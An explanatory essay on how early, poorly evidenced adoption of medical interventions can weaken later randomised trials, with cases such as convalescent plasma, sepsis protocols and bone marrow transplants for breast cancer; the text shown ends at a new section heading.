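# How premature deployment of weak interventions can crowd out better later evidence

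## Background: controlled comparison and the claim about early adoption

Premature deployment is the wide use of an intervention before there is good enough evidence to show whether it works. An intervention is anything people introduce to change an outcome, such as a drug, a piece of software, a safety technique or a rule. A weak intervention does little or no good, or much less than an alternative that already exists or is on its way. Deploying one gives people something that does not help them. A less visible harm is crowding out, in which early use of one intervention lowers the chance that good evidence or a better intervention arrives later. Early use can make it difficult to find out whether the intervention works, and it can fill the place that a better one would have taken.

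Most of the evidence on crowding out comes from medicine. Specialists in health technology assessment, the field that advises health systems on which treatments and devices to pay for, have worried about crowding out since the 1980s. The same worry applies to AI products, AI safety techniques and early AI rules, but there is much less evidence in those areas.

### Why a fair test needs a comparison

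Suppose a hospital puts tight, thigh-length stockings on its stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the deep veins of the leg, as national stroke guidelines recommended, and nine in ten patients develop no clot. To tell whether the stockings helped, the hospital needs to know how many patients would have stayed free of clots without them. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) summarises a trial that made this comparison. Researchers divided about 2,500 patients, all within a week of a stroke, into a group with stockings and a group without. Clots appeared in 10% of the patients with stockings and 10.5% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Adverse events were more common with the stockings, at 5% against 1%.

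The patients without stockings were the control group, the people in a study who do not get the intervention and who show what happens without it. A control group is useful only to the extent that it resembles the other group. If doctors had decided who wore the stockings, they might have picked the frailest patients, and then any difference in clots could have come from frailty. A randomised trial instead uses chance to decide which people (or other units, such as wards or towns) receive an intervention. With enough people, chance spreads frailty, age and everything else roughly evenly between the groups, including things that nobody thought to measure. Cook (2009) explains in *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis* that researchers can then attribute a difference in results to the treatments rather than to another factor, known or unknown.

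Impressions from before and after treatment offer no such protection. People tend to seek treatment when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. Some improve because they expect to. Doctors choose which patients to try a new therapy on, and they are more likely to publish their successes. *From “Promising Report” to “Standard Procedure”* (McKinlay, 1981) presents counts by the physician Thomas Chalmers that suggest how much this matters. In 1970, medical journals carried 77 papers on coronary artery surgery, covering more than 5,000 patients. Only two had controls, and both were unfavourable to the operation. Another 61 uncontrolled studies produced enthusiastic support for emergency surgery on bleeding ulcers, while the three available controlled trials did not show that surgery was better. Chalmers was campaigning for randomised trials and presumably chose striking examples,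 and two or three trials are weak grounds for rejecting an operation. Still, Cook also notes that randomised and non-randomised studies of the same question can differ in the direction of an effect as well as its size.

A controlled trial can confirm part of what a treatment's enthusiasts claim. McKinlay describes a later randomised trial of bypass surgery in almost 600 patients with stable angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart), which excluded patients with a blocked left main coronary artery. Surgery reduced the pain, but over a follow-up of 21 to 36 months the surgical patients survived no better than those on medical treatment. Surgeons could see the pain relief in the clinic, but they needed a comparison group to find out whether surgery improved survival.

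### Equipoise

Random assignment raises an ethical problem because a doctor owes each patient the best known treatment, and a coin toss seems to fail that duty. The usual answer is equipoise, which the HTA Glossary defines as genuine uncertainty about which of two or more options should be the standard of care. Many people regard it as a condition for an ethical trial. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, used the term "theoretical equipoise" for an exact balance of evidence, as the individual doctor sees it. A hunch or the results from the first pair of patients can upset that balance, so hardly any trial could start and finish under it. Freedman instead proposed "clinical equipoise", which exists when competent experts honestly disagree about the preferred treatment. A doctor who favours one treatment may then enrol patients, provided that she recognises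 that responsible colleagues favour the other. Freedman also required the trial to have a reasonable prospect of settling the dispute.

Clinical equipoise justifies most trials, but it also makes their ethics depend on professional opinion, which can change without new evidence. In Cook's example, surgeons adopted keyhole gallbladder removal rapidly and haphazardly, and randomised trials came only after much of the profession was convinced. One could argue that such a consensus should not count, because Freedman gave no ethical weight to a treatment preference based on less than "evidence publicly presented and convincing to the clinical community". This argument may not help much in practice, because a trial still needs surgeons who are willing to take part.

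### Too early, then too late

The best-known statement of the problem is a remark by the health economist Martin Buxton, which Blencowe and Blazeby date to 1987 in *Beyond Buxton* (2016). Its wording varies. Cook calls it Buxton's law and gives it as "It is always too early [for rigorous evaluation] until suddenly it's too late".

The first half of the remark is partly justified, because a new operation changes as surgeons refine it, and each surgeon needs practice. When a randomised trial of a newer form of stomach cancer surgery found more complications than earlier studies, critics replied that the surgeons in the trial were still learning. Under IDEAL, a five-stage framework for evaluating new operations, a randomised trial should therefore wait until the procedure is stable and surgeons have enough experience of it. Blencowe and Blazeby accept this but point out that the field lacks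 good methods for judging when a procedure has reached that point. *Trials and fast changing technologies* describes the same problem for devices that manufacturers keep improving. Researchers who start early may end up with a comparison that looks irrelevant, but if they wait, they may lose the chance to collect good data.

Chalmers, whom McKinlay quotes at length, thought that delaying a controlled trial tends to prevent it from happening. A doctor with a promising therapy first tries it on a series of patients, without controls, to settle the dose and work out whom to treat. If the results look good, the doctor feels unable to withhold the therapy from anyone. If they look bad, giving it to more people seems wrong, even though the choice of patients may have been at fault. If they look much like the results of existing treatments, there is little reason to run a trial. Chalmers concluded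 that doctors should randomise from the first patient. Freedman objected that details such as dosage often have to come from uncontrolled work in people. Both points seem right, since some early use is necessary to design a good trial but can also prevent one.

Ballini, Minozzi and colleagues (2010) put it more bluntly in *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA*, writing that early adoption often proves to be a "research killer". They argued that once a technology is in routine practice, there is less drive and economic interest to produce further evidence, and recruiting and randomising patients raises more ethical problems. They presented this as a lesson from past experience and did not measure how often it happens.

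Two district hospitals in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna had received surgical robots, costing roughly €1.8 million to €2 million each, as gifts from non-profit organisations. None of the published studies that the researchers reviewed had assessed survival or the recurrence of disease. The regional health authority asked hospitals not to buy or accept any more robots until an evaluation was complete. Although adoption had begun before this evidence was available, the authority intervened while most hospitals still had no robot. Local surgeons then proposed two trials comparing robotic surgery with ordinary keyhole surgery.

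### The claim in three steps

Buxton's remark and the "research killer" phrase are easy to agree with and hard to check, partly because each runs several claims together. Taken apart, the claim about early adoption has three steps:

1. Use of the intervention ran ahead of the evidence for it.
2. That use reduced the amount or the quality of later evidence.
3. As a result, a better option came late or never came.

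The first step is common. Herrera-Perez and colleagues reviewed 3,017 reports of randomised trials in three leading medical journals, covering 2003 to 2017 for two of them and 2011 to 2017 for the third. Of these, 1,644 tested established practices. In 396 cases, about a quarter, the established practice proved no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care, which the researchers call a medical reversal. That share is not the failure rate of medicine as a whole, since researchers may well prefer to test practices they already doubt. All 396 cases come from trials that somebody managed to run, so the count is strong evidence for the first step but almost none for the second, because a practice too entrenched to test would not appear in it.

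The second step, that early use prevented some evidence from being gathered, is harder to establish. It requires estimating how much evidence would have been gathered without early use, and there is no control group for that comparison. The available signs are mostly indirect, such as a trial that closes because it cannot recruit enough participants. The third step requires all of this and an identifiable better option that was delayed or prevented.

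Internal mammary artery ligation, in which surgeons tied off arteries in the chest in the hope of relieving angina, is an ordinary case that supports part of the claim. According to Cook, the operation was popular until two small randomised trials, some 20 years after it was first proposed, showed no benefit over placebo surgery. McKinlay, again drawing on Chalmers, reports 152 English-language studies of it by 1972, of which two had proper controls. The first step of the claim therefore holds here. The second is plausible, because a great deal of effort went into studies that could not answer the question, and the answer took two decades. But small trials settled the matter once someone ran them, so the operation's popularity had not made testing impossible. As for the third step, neither Cook nor McKinlay names a better treatment that the operation held back.

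This pattern is typical. Many cases establish the first step, fewer establish the second, and very few establish the third. A case supports the full claim only if it establishes all three, which is the standard for the cases below.

A case that stops at the first step can still do harm. Doctors prescribed clofibrate, a drug that was supposed to prevent heart attacks by lowering cholesterol, for thirteen years before it was properly evaluated. McKinlay reports that regular users then turned out to be 25 percent more likely to die, from a broad range of disorders, than people on a placebo. That harm fell on the people who took the drug. Crowding out can occur without any such harm. An intervention that is cheap, safe and inert could still draw patients away from trials or lead a hospital to believe that it has already dealt with a problem. The loss would then fall mostly on later patients,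 who would have no way of knowing about it.

### What early use can consume

If early use does reduce later evidence or block a better option, it must do so by using something up. There are at least five candidates:

- Untreated people to compare with. When an intervention is available everywhere, members of the control group can get it too. Cook cites a trial of surgery for slipped discs in which 45% of the patients in the non-surgical group had surgery anyway, while only 60% of those in the surgical group did.
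- Willingness to be randomised. Doctors who are excited by an apparent breakthrough often argue that a trial would be unethical, as McCulloch, in *The role of randomised trials in surgery*, observes. Patients may also see less reason to enter a trial if their health system already pays for the treatment, a risk that Hutton, Trueman and Henshall (2007), in *Coverage with Evidence Development*, raise for schemes that fund a treatment while research continues.
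- Trial participants. The number of eligible people is finite, and studies of a weak intervention can absorb those whom a study of a better one needs. Hydroxychloroquine, the malaria drug that doctors tried against Covid-19 in 2020, is the main example.
- Clean outcome data. Once staff act on a tool's output, their records reflect the tool and their response to it as well as the underlying problem. This affects hospital sepsis alerts, which are software warnings that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection.
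- Adoption slots. An adoption slot is a limited place that an intervention fills, such as a budget line, staff attention, a software integration or a rule on the books. Emilia-Romagna got its robots as gifts, but the cost of using and maintaining them still fell on public funds. Slots are also hard to empty: Hutton and colleagues report a general consensus that withdrawing coverage is politically harder than refusing it at the start, even when the case against the treatment is equally strong. A filled slot can therefore keep a better option out even when the evidence for that option is excellent.

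## How early use weakens the control group

Wide use of an intervention can weaken a trial's control group in three ways. People in the control group may get the intervention anyway. People who could have joined the trial may get it elsewhere instead, which slows recruitment. And ordinary care, which most control groups receive, may come to include so much of the intervention that both groups receive nearly the same treatment.

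### Controls who get the treatment anyway

Trial researchers call this contamination, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that 20% of patients die without a drug and 10% die with it, a true effect of 10 percentage points. If 30% of the control group obtain the drug, deaths in that group fall to 17%. If 10% of the patients assigned to the drug never take it, deaths in their group rise to 11%. The measured difference is then 6 points. In general, if a share c of the controls get the treatment and a share d of the treated group do not:

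measured effect = (1 − c − d) × true effect

The formula assumes that the people who switch are typical of their group and respond to the treatment like everyone else.

The number of participants a trial needs depends on the inverse square of the difference it has to detect, so half the difference takes four times the people. Contamination therefore multiplies the required sample by 1/(1 − c − d)². Penn State's *Adjustment Factors for Sample Size Calculations* applies the same formula to a trial that would ordinarily need 200 people in each group. If 20% of the controls start the treatment and 10% of the treated group stop it, the trial needs 409 in each. With d at zero, the multipliers are:

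| Controls who get the treatment | Share of the true effect that remains | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | about 1.6 times |
| 30% | 70% | about 2.0 times |
| 50% | 50% | 4 times |
| 80% | 20% | 25 times |

Most trials fall near the top of this table. In trials of complex mental health interventions, typically about one control in eight got the intervention, according to *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, and that calls for roughly 30% more participants. Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, argued that a larger sample is often the best remedy. The usual alternative is to randomise whole clinics or villages, which keeps treated and untreated people apart. But such trials can end up with different sorts of people in each group, and they are usually much larger. Torgerson estimated that they need fewer participants only when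 contamination exceeds 30%. Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues (2021), in *Contamination*, add that when a new treatment is compared with usual care, contamination pushes the result towards no difference, so if nothing else is wrong with the trial, its result is a lower bound on the true effect.

Extra participants make a small difference easier to tell from chance, but they do not restore it to its full size. Researchers also cannot safely drop the people who switched. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* explains that this means assuming that people who keep to their assigned treatment are comparable with those who do not, which nobody can verify. In the slipped-disc trial that Cook cites, an extreme case, so many patients in both groups departed from their assigned treatment that, by the formula, only 15% of the true effect remained. The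 trial therefore needed about 44 times as many participants as it would have without switching. Even that estimate may be optimistic, because the controls who went on to have surgery may well have been those in the most pain.

Contamination made a very large trial of prostate cancer screening hard to interpret. The PSA test measures a protein in the blood that can indicate the disease. In the United States, the PLCO trial randomly assigned more than 76,000 men to annual screening or usual care. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era* reports 5.5 deaths from prostate cancer per 10,000 men per year in the screened group and 5.9 in the control group, a difference that chance could explain. However, more than 80% of the control group had PSA tests outside the trial.

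Later modelling suggested that, with less contamination, the trial would have been consistent with a 27% to 32% reduction in these deaths. A rough calculation gives this some support. If screening prevents 30% of deaths and 80% of the controls get the full benefit, the screened group should have about 8% fewer deaths than the controls. The trial recorded 7% fewer. But the same result is compatible with screening that prevents no deaths at all, so the trial could not show whether the test had a benefit. Contamination dilutes harms in the same way, so a trial like this could also miss harm from a widely used treatment.

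Contamination also builds up over time, which matters in trials of slow diseases. *Prostate-specific antigen testing and opportunistic prostate cancer screening* used English medical records to estimate how many men had PSA tests during a British screening trial. It found that 10% had been tested after five years, 23% after ten and 36% after fifteen. At 36%, a trial needs about 2.4 times as many participants as it would without contamination, but researchers have to fix its size at the start.

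### Patients who take the treatment elsewhere

Use outside a trial also affects how quickly the trial can recruit. If a trial needs N people, m people become eligible each month, a share s of them take the treatment elsewhere and a share a of the rest agree to join, then:

months to recruit = N / (m × a × (1 − s))

If a trial needs 1,000 people, and half of the 200 patients eligible each month are willing to join, it finishes recruiting in 10 months. If 60% of eligible patients take the treatment outside the trial, only 80 a month remain, 40 of them join, and recruitment takes 25 months. If 30% of the controls also get the treatment, the trial needs about 2,040 people, and recruitment takes about 51 months. The two effects multiply because the trial needs more people while fewer are available. This assumes that half of the remaining patients still agree to take part, but wide use can also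 make people less willing to be randomised.

In an epidemic, a delay that long can ruin a trial, because cases may run out before it finishes. Researchers raised this worry in 2020 about convalescent plasma, the liquid part of the blood of people who have recovered from an infection. Doctors hoped the antibodies in it would help patients with Covid-19. In April the Mayo Clinic opened an expanded access programme (a way for US patients to get an unapproved treatment outside a trial) for a planned 5,000 people. *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States* (Senefeld, Johnson et al., 2021) reports that the programme had enrolled 105,717 people by 23 August and given plasma to 94,287 of them, with no control group. That day the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, authorised emergency use of plasma, and the programme stopped enrolling.

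The randomised trials were far smaller. *Trump's push to approve COVID-19 convalescent plasma treatment could delay efforts* (Edney, 2020) reports that by August the access programme had treated almost 70,000 people, while a trial led by New York University had enrolled 190 of the 300 patients it wanted and two trials at Johns Hopkins University had enrolled 60 of 1,100. Mila Ortigoza, who led the New York trial, said that many hospital patients chose the Mayo programme because they wanted to be certain of getting plasma. *Evidence for Convalescent Plasma Coronavirus Treatment Lags behind Excitement* (Scientific American, 2020) reports complaints from other US researchers that the programme drew away plasma donors as well as patients.

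The Johns Hopkins figures are weaker evidence of crowding out than they look. Those trials tested plasma for preventing infection and for treating it early, whereas the Mayo programme accepted only hospital patients. The programme could have competed with the trials for donated plasma, but it was not treating the people they wanted to enrol. Shmuel Shoham, who co-led the trials, pointed to a lack of trust in the communities the virus hit hardest. The outpatient trial eventually recruited 1,225 people, though *Symptom Duration and Resolution With Early Outpatient Treatment of Convalescent Plasma* shows that this took from June 2020 to October 2021. Ortigoza's account of patients choosing between her trial and the programme is better evidence, but it comes from one trial leader and includes no figures.

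In *Estimated Clinical Trial Capacity of Sites Participating in the COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma*, Gustafson, Patel and colleagues (2022) looked up 2,239 of the programme's sites in the main US register of trials to gauge how many of its patients could have been in a trial. Over two-thirds of the sites had started no Covid-19 trial of any kind before the emergency authorisation, and nearly half had started no trial at all in the two years before the pandemic. Without the access programme, patients at those sites would probably have received no plasma. But 378 sites did start a randomised trial of some drug or biological treatment for Covid-19, and only 78 started one of plasma. The other 300 were able to randomise Covid-19 patients but did not do so for plasma, though some of them were presumably right to spend their effort on other treatments. Gustafson and colleagues did not know how many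 of the programme's patients were at the sites with research capacity, but the number of patients required was small. One in fifty of the people who received plasma would have been almost 1,900 people, more than the New York and Johns Hopkins trials together were trying to enrol.

Senefeld and colleagues, who ran the programme, defend it on several grounds. It reached every state, including areas with no trials, and excluded nobody for reasons such as pregnancy or imprisonment. It showed that serious reactions to the transfusion were rare (under 1%). They argue that trials were slow because research is difficult in a public health crisis, and that the programme gave some indication of whether plasma worked. US rules forbid expanded access that interferes with important trials, and the programme sent its data to the FDA throughout.

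The safety data were valuable, since detecting rare reactions takes large numbers of patients and these reactions occur within hours of a transfusion. The evidence on benefit was much weaker. The programme had no untreated patients, so the Mayo team compared people who happened to receive plasma rich in antibodies with people whose plasma had few. Those who got the richer plasma were less likely to die, but the doses were not assigned at random, and the comparison could not show whether weak plasma was better or worse than none. Of the patients who enrolled in April and received plasma, 36% died within 30 days, compared with 22% of those who enrolled in August. Treatment may have improved, or the later patients may have been less ill. A control group would have been subject to the same changes, which would have helped separate them from the effect of the plasma.

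A trial can still enrol patients when the treatment is available outside it. *Evaluation of a COVID-19 convalescent plasma program at a U.S. academic medical* describes a hospital where doctors at first gave more plasma through the access programme than through their own randomised trial. They had not been able to stockpile enough plasma with measured antibody levels before patients arrived, and they feared that a trial would delay treatment. When emergency authorisation replaced the programme, the hospital switched to the trial, and patients in it got their infusions about as quickly as those outside it. The delay in using the trial was therefore due at least partly to an unfounded fear.

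Trials did eventually give an answer for most patients. *Association between convalescent plasma treatment and mortality in COVID-19* pooled 33 randomised trials with 16,477 patients and did not find that plasma reduced deaths. Its estimate was precise enough to exclude a meaningful benefit. People with weakened immune systems may be an exception. *COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma for the Treatment of Immunocompromised Patients* found a 37% lower risk of death in this group, but only three of its eight studies were randomised, and it rated the evidence as low quality. Results in outpatients were mixed. A later review, *The Role of Convalescent Plasma in COVID-19*, calls plasma effective for both outpatients and inpatients, and attributes the disappointing results to early trials that were badly designed and sometimes used plasma with too few antibodies.

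The pooled trials are the better guide to how plasma affects the average hospital patient. But if dose, timing and immune status matter, a large American trial in the summer of 2020 could have begun to show which patients benefited. The access programme probably slowed at least one US trial, though nobody has measured by how much. Researchers in Britain and elsewhere were also testing plasma, so the programme could not prevent an answer altogether.

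### Ordinary care that absorbs the treatment

The comparison in a trial weakens when the care that everyone receives becomes more like the intervention, even if the trial recruits on time and participants stick to their assigned treatment.

Early goal-directed therapy is a protocol for the first six hours of treating severe sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs, and septic shock, in which blood pressure also falls dangerously. Doctors identify the patient early, give antibiotics and treat the source of the infection. They then give fluids until the pressure in a large vein near the heart reaches a target, and use drugs to raise blood pressure. If a catheter shows too little oxygen in the blood returning to the heart, they may add blood transfusions or drugs that strengthen the heartbeat.

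Rivers and colleagues published a randomised trial of the protocol in 2001, with 263 patients at a single US hospital. In the trial, 44.3% of patients died with the protocol and 56.9% with usual care, according to *Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock*. *Early goal-directed therapy in severe sepsis and septic shock* describes how the protocol then spread widely, becoming part of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's standard package of care and of the measures used by the National Quality Forum and the federal agency that runs Medicare. This adoption rested on a small randomised trial that nobody had yet repeated on a large scale.

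The large trials came more than a decade later: ProCESS in the United States, ARISE in Australia and New Zealand, and ProMISe in England, with 4,183 patients in total. None showed that the protocol saved lives. In ProCESS, 21.0% of patients on the protocol died, against 18.9% of those whose doctors chose their treatment. *Fluids or vasopressors for the initial resuscitation of septic shock* reports that an analysis of the individual records of 3,723 patients also found no reduction in deaths.

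By then, usual care differed greatly from what Rivers's control patients had received. *Recognizing and managing sepsis*, by members of the ProCESS team, explains that in all three groups of that trial, doctors recognised sepsis early and gave antibiotics, and patients received an average of more than four litres of fluid by the sixth hour. Levy (2014), in *Early goal-directed therapy*, therefore asked what "usual care" meant in these trials and whether it resembled care in an ordinary emergency department.

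Control-group deaths may have fallen from 57% to 19% because the protocol worked and hospitals had made it part of usual care, but there are other possible causes. Rivers's hospital had unusually high mortality from sepsis before the trial began. Its patients also had higher blood lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, than those in ProCESS, although a general score of illness severity was similar. And a result from 263 patients at one hospital may have been too good to hold up elsewhere. The later trials cannot separate these explanations, because by then no hospital could reasonably have given a control group the sepsis care of the late 1990s.

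Applying the dilution formula to each part of the protocol separately helps to show what the three trials could still establish. Nearly all the controls received early antibiotics and fluids, so c was close to 1 for those parts and the trials could provide almost no evidence about their value. The share who received catheter-guided treatment was presumably much lower, so there was still a contrast to measure. The trials therefore gave good evidence that the mandatory catheter and its targets add little or nothing for patients who already get prompt antibiotics and fluids. This is useful because the catheter and targets were the more invasive and demanding parts of the protocol.

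The trials were less able to rule out a small benefit. Each had enough patients to detect a reduction in the death rate of 6 to 8 percentage points. Rivers's protocol had prevented about 22% of the deaths that occurred under usual care. In the ProCESS control group, where 18.9% of patients died, a 22% reduction would be only about 4 points, which a single trial could easily miss. The analysis of 3,723 patients had a better chance of detecting a difference that small, so its negative result deserves more weight than that of any single trial.

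### When the treatment works

Effective interventions also end control groups, as happened with the Covid-19 vaccines. In December 2020 the United States authorised vaccines for emergency use while trials were still following people who had received a placebo. *The ethics of clinical research in the era of COVID-19* reports that Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna and Janssen had already planned to unblind placebo recipients, or tell them what they had received, if they were eligible for an authorised vaccine and wanted to leave. Moderna's trial unblinded its participants and offered the vaccine to the placebo group soon after authorisation, and Janssen's began doing so in February 2021, according to *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure to Conduct Phase 3 COVID-19*.

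The argument for unblinding concerns harm to the placebo group. The trials were due to follow people for one to two years, and *Vaccine trials during a pandemic* points out that some placebo recipients would predictably fall ill or die in that time from a disease the vaccine could have prevented. These people had accepted risks to test the vaccine. Clinical equipoise no longer held on whether the vaccines prevented illness in the short term.

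An expert group convened by the World Health Organization argued that placebo-controlled vaccine trials should continue while they were still feasible and ethical, because only they would give reliable information on long-term safety and on how long protection lasted. It proposed running new placebo trials in countries that did not yet have access to the authorised vaccines. *A new definition for global bioethics* treats this as a double standard. The group had described the vaccines as still investigational, which was legally correct, but the paper objects that this was misleading when millions of people were already receiving them. The group was right that researchers would lose this information without placebo trials, but its proposal would have placed the burden of obtaining it on people who were unvaccinated only because their countries had no supply.

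Researchers can still learn from a trial after the placebo group is vaccinated. They can compare people vaccinated at the start with people vaccinated months later, over the same weeks and in the same places. If the first group has more infections, protection is probably fading. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes a statistical method for this, developed around the Moderna trial, which allows for changes in the prevalence of the virus and for the possibility that people who choose vaccination differ in their risk of infection. The method is less reliable once people know whether they first received the vaccine or the placebo, because they may behave differently. PREVENT-19, a trial of another vaccine, reduced this problem from April 2021 by giving a second round of injections to everyone who was still blinded, so that both groups were vaccinated without learning who had been vaccinated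 first. No such design can recover a long-term comparison with people who never had the vaccine, which would be the most direct way to detect a harm that appears late.

The vaccine trials produced their main results before they lost their control groups, whereas plasma was in wide use before its trials had produced theirs. Getting the main result first matters more than keeping the control group indefinitely, but this protects only the interventions that are tested early. AstraZeneca was still running its US trial when its competitors' vaccines were authorised, and had to unblind participants ahead of schedule so that those on placebo could take one of them. A developer that starts after that point can compare its vaccine with an authorised one, but the difference between two effective vaccines is likely to be much smaller than between a vaccine and a placebo, so detecting it takes a far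 larger trial.

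## How early use makes people unwilling to be randomised

A randomised trial needs patients and doctors who are willing to let chance decide the treatment. Wide use can remove this willingness long before good evidence exists. Doctors who adopt a treatment early report that their patients did well, other doctors copy them, and after some years withholding the treatment looks like neglect. This can happen without anyone being careless, because people who learn sensibly from each other's choices can still all end up using something useless.

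### Informational cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives a simple model of how this happens. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice is to copy those who chose earlier, regardless of her own information.

The model is easy to apply to doctors who decide, one after another, whether to adopt a new treatment. The treatment is either good or useless, and at the start both are equally likely. Adopting it costs half of what a good treatment is worth, so a doctor adopts it if she thinks it is more likely to be good than useless. Each doctor has a private signal, such as an impression from a few patients, which is right with probability p. She can see what earlier doctors chose but not what their signals were. If the two possibilities look equally likely, she tosses a coin.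 With p at 70%, the process runs as follows:

1. The first doctor follows her own signal, since she has nothing else to go on.
2. The second doctor can work out the first doctor's signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees, he does the same as she did. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If both of them adopted the treatment, the third doctor adopts it too, whatever her own signal. Two adoptions raise the probability that the treatment is good to about 75%, and an unfavourable signal of her own only lowers it to 57%. Two rejections have the opposite effect. If the first two doctors chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third doctor is in the same position as the first.
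4. A doctor who ignores her own signal reveals nothing by her choice. The next doctor therefore has no more to go on than she had, and copies too, as does everyone after that.

Now suppose that the treatment is useless. The first doctor adopts it if her signal is wrong, which has a probability of 0.3. The second then adopts it if his signal is also wrong (0.3), or if his signal is right and the coin comes up for adoption (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35). The probability that both adopt is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. The probability that they choose differently is 0.21, and in that case the process starts again with the next pair. The probability that everyone ends up adopting the useless treatment is therefore 0.195 / (1 − 0.21), or about 25%. In general:

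probability of a wrong cascade = (1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

The chance that the doctors settle on the wrong answer is 37% when signals are right 60% of the time, and 6% when they are right 90% of the time. In the main example, a doctor who used only her own signal would be wrong 30% of the time, so the agreement of thousands of doctors is barely more reliable than the opinion of one. If the doctors could see each other's signals, the evidence would keep accumulating and they would almost certainly reach the right answer.

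The result depends on several assumptions. Doctors see choices but not the reasons for them, and they never learn how earlier patients fared. Their signals are independent, and they must adopt a treatment fully or not at all. A doctor who could adopt it by degrees would reveal more of what she knew. Real doctors talk to each other and publish their results, which should make wrong cascades rarer. But if most published results come from uncontrolled series of hand-picked patients, they may all err in the same direction, and more of them will not correct the mistake. The 25% is an illustration, not an estimate of how often medicine goes wrong.

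Cascades are also fragile because they rest on the choices of a few early people, however many have copied them since. A public signal slightly weaker than one doctor's private signal can be enough to make people consult their own information again, and so can a better-informed person late in the line. Bikhchandani and colleagues modelled a line of 1,000 people whose private signals are right 75% of the time. People settle on the correct choice 81% of the time without public information, 86% with an average of one public signal, and 98% with ten.

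In the model, early adoption should do no lasting damage, because a little public information can correct a mistaken fashion and such information arrives at the same rate however popular the treatment is. In medicine, early use can crowd out evidence because the best public information comes from randomised trials, which can be hard to run once a treatment is popular. People may also conform to avoid penalties, regardless of what they know, and this pressure can grow as more people adopt the treatment. Both problems arose with a treatment for breast cancer.

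### Bone marrow transplant for breast cancer

High doses of chemotherapy destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. To get around this, doctors treating breast cancer began in the late 1970s to remove some of a patient's own stem cells (the cells from which blood cells develop), give her chemotherapy at two to ten times the usual dose, and then return the cells. The first evidence came from uncontrolled studies of whether tumours shrank. In 1993 the oncologist William Peters and colleagues reported that their patients stayed free of relapse for longer than earlier patients who had received ordinary treatment (Howard, Kenline and colleagues, 2010, *Is comparative effectiveness research effective?*). Peters's patients may have done better because they were healthier to begin with.

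GAO's *Health Insurance* (1996), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, estimates that the number of breast cancer patients receiving a transplant rose from 522 in 1989 to 4,000 in 1994. The office interviewed 12 health insurers. Seven called the transplant experimental and four others said it was not yet standard therapy, but all 12 paid for it, and only one required patients to join a clinical trial.

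Two of the insurers said they covered the transplant because it had become common and other insurers covered it. This resembles a cascade, since they were following others' choices despite their own doubts about the evidence. In September 1994 the agency that runs health insurance for US federal employees gave a similar reason when it ordered all its plans to cover the transplant, whether or not patients were in a trial. But nine of the 12 insurers mentioned lawsuits. A California jury had awarded $89 million after an insurer refused to pay for a transplant. By June 1995 at least seven states had passed laws on coverage. Fear of penalties probably mattered at least as much as copying.

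Meanwhile the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the US government's cancer research agency, was sponsoring three randomised trials meant to enrol about 2,000 women. GAO found that two were recruiting at about half the expected rate, and that a fourth trial had closed because too few women joined. Only about 5% of the breast cancer patients who received transplants were in the randomised trials. At 4,000 transplants a year, all three trials could have filled in six months if the women receiving transplants had been eligible and willing to join.

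Many women were understandably unwilling to be randomised. A woman who believed that the transplant was her best chance could be certain of getting it outside a trial, but would have perhaps an even chance of getting it if she joined one. Testing Treatments' *The struggle for unbiased evidence*, which draws on a 1999 newspaper investigation, reports that the trials' consent forms described the patient's grim prognosis and said there was no evidence that transplants were better than standard therapy. Outside a trial, an enthusiastic doctor might tell her that a transplant could save her life. Researchers had expected two of the trials to take about three years to enrol some 1,000 women, but they took seven.

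Smaller studies, many without control groups, were competing for the same patients, so availability outside trials was probably not the only cause of the delay. CancerNetwork's *More Insurers Covering ABMT, Despite Lack of Efficacy Data* reports that insurers increasingly paid for transplants outside studies while refusing to reimburse women who joined trials. This gave patients a financial reason to avoid randomisation, whatever they believed. Many insurers had previously covered the transplant only in trials, but the National Institutes of Health told GAO that this became untenable, particularly after the order covering federal employees.

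Because the trials were slow, false evidence also had time to influence patients and doctors. The Incidental Economist's *The rise and fall of bone marrow transplantation for breast cancer* describes a randomised trial published by a South African team in 1995, in which women who received the transplant survived for 90 weeks, against 45 for the controls. The trial had influenced opinion for several years by the time an investigation concluded that the lead researcher had made up the data.

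A Dutch trial found no benefit in 1998. In May 1999 researchers presented two American trials and one Swedish trial, and none showed that women lived longer after a transplant. A year later, according to Howard and colleagues, the number of transplants had fallen to less than a fifth of its 1998 peak. Laws requiring coverage, eventually in force in 11 states, did not noticeably slow the decline. Hospitals that had enrolled patients in the trials took longer to stop, a median of 21 months from January 1999 compared with 15 for all hospitals, perhaps because some were still running other trials. A later analysis, summarised by the breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen, covered six randomised trials with 850 women whose cancer had spread. It found that the transplant delayed the return or progression of the disease but did not improve overall survival, and caused more deaths from treatment.

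The case comes close to establishing all three steps of the claim about early adoption. Doctors used transplants widely long before there was good evidence for them, and there are good reasons to think that this slowed the trials. Women gave up a better option that already existed, ordinary chemotherapy, for a more toxic treatment that did not help them live longer. At 4,000 transplants a year, a four-year delay would mean about 16,000 procedures. This is only a rough guide to the delay's effect, because nobody knows how much faster the trials would have gone if transplants had been available only inside them. Supporters might also have dismissed an earlier negative result by arguing that the technique was still improving.

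The collapse in confidence also created a recruitment problem, because people who are convinced that a treatment is useless have as little reason to accept randomisation as people who are convinced that it works. After the negative findings, the NCI's director appealed to oncologists to support a large transplant trial that was still open. CancerNetwork reports that the trial had enrolled just over 500 of the 1,000 patients it needed.

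### The pulmonary artery catheter

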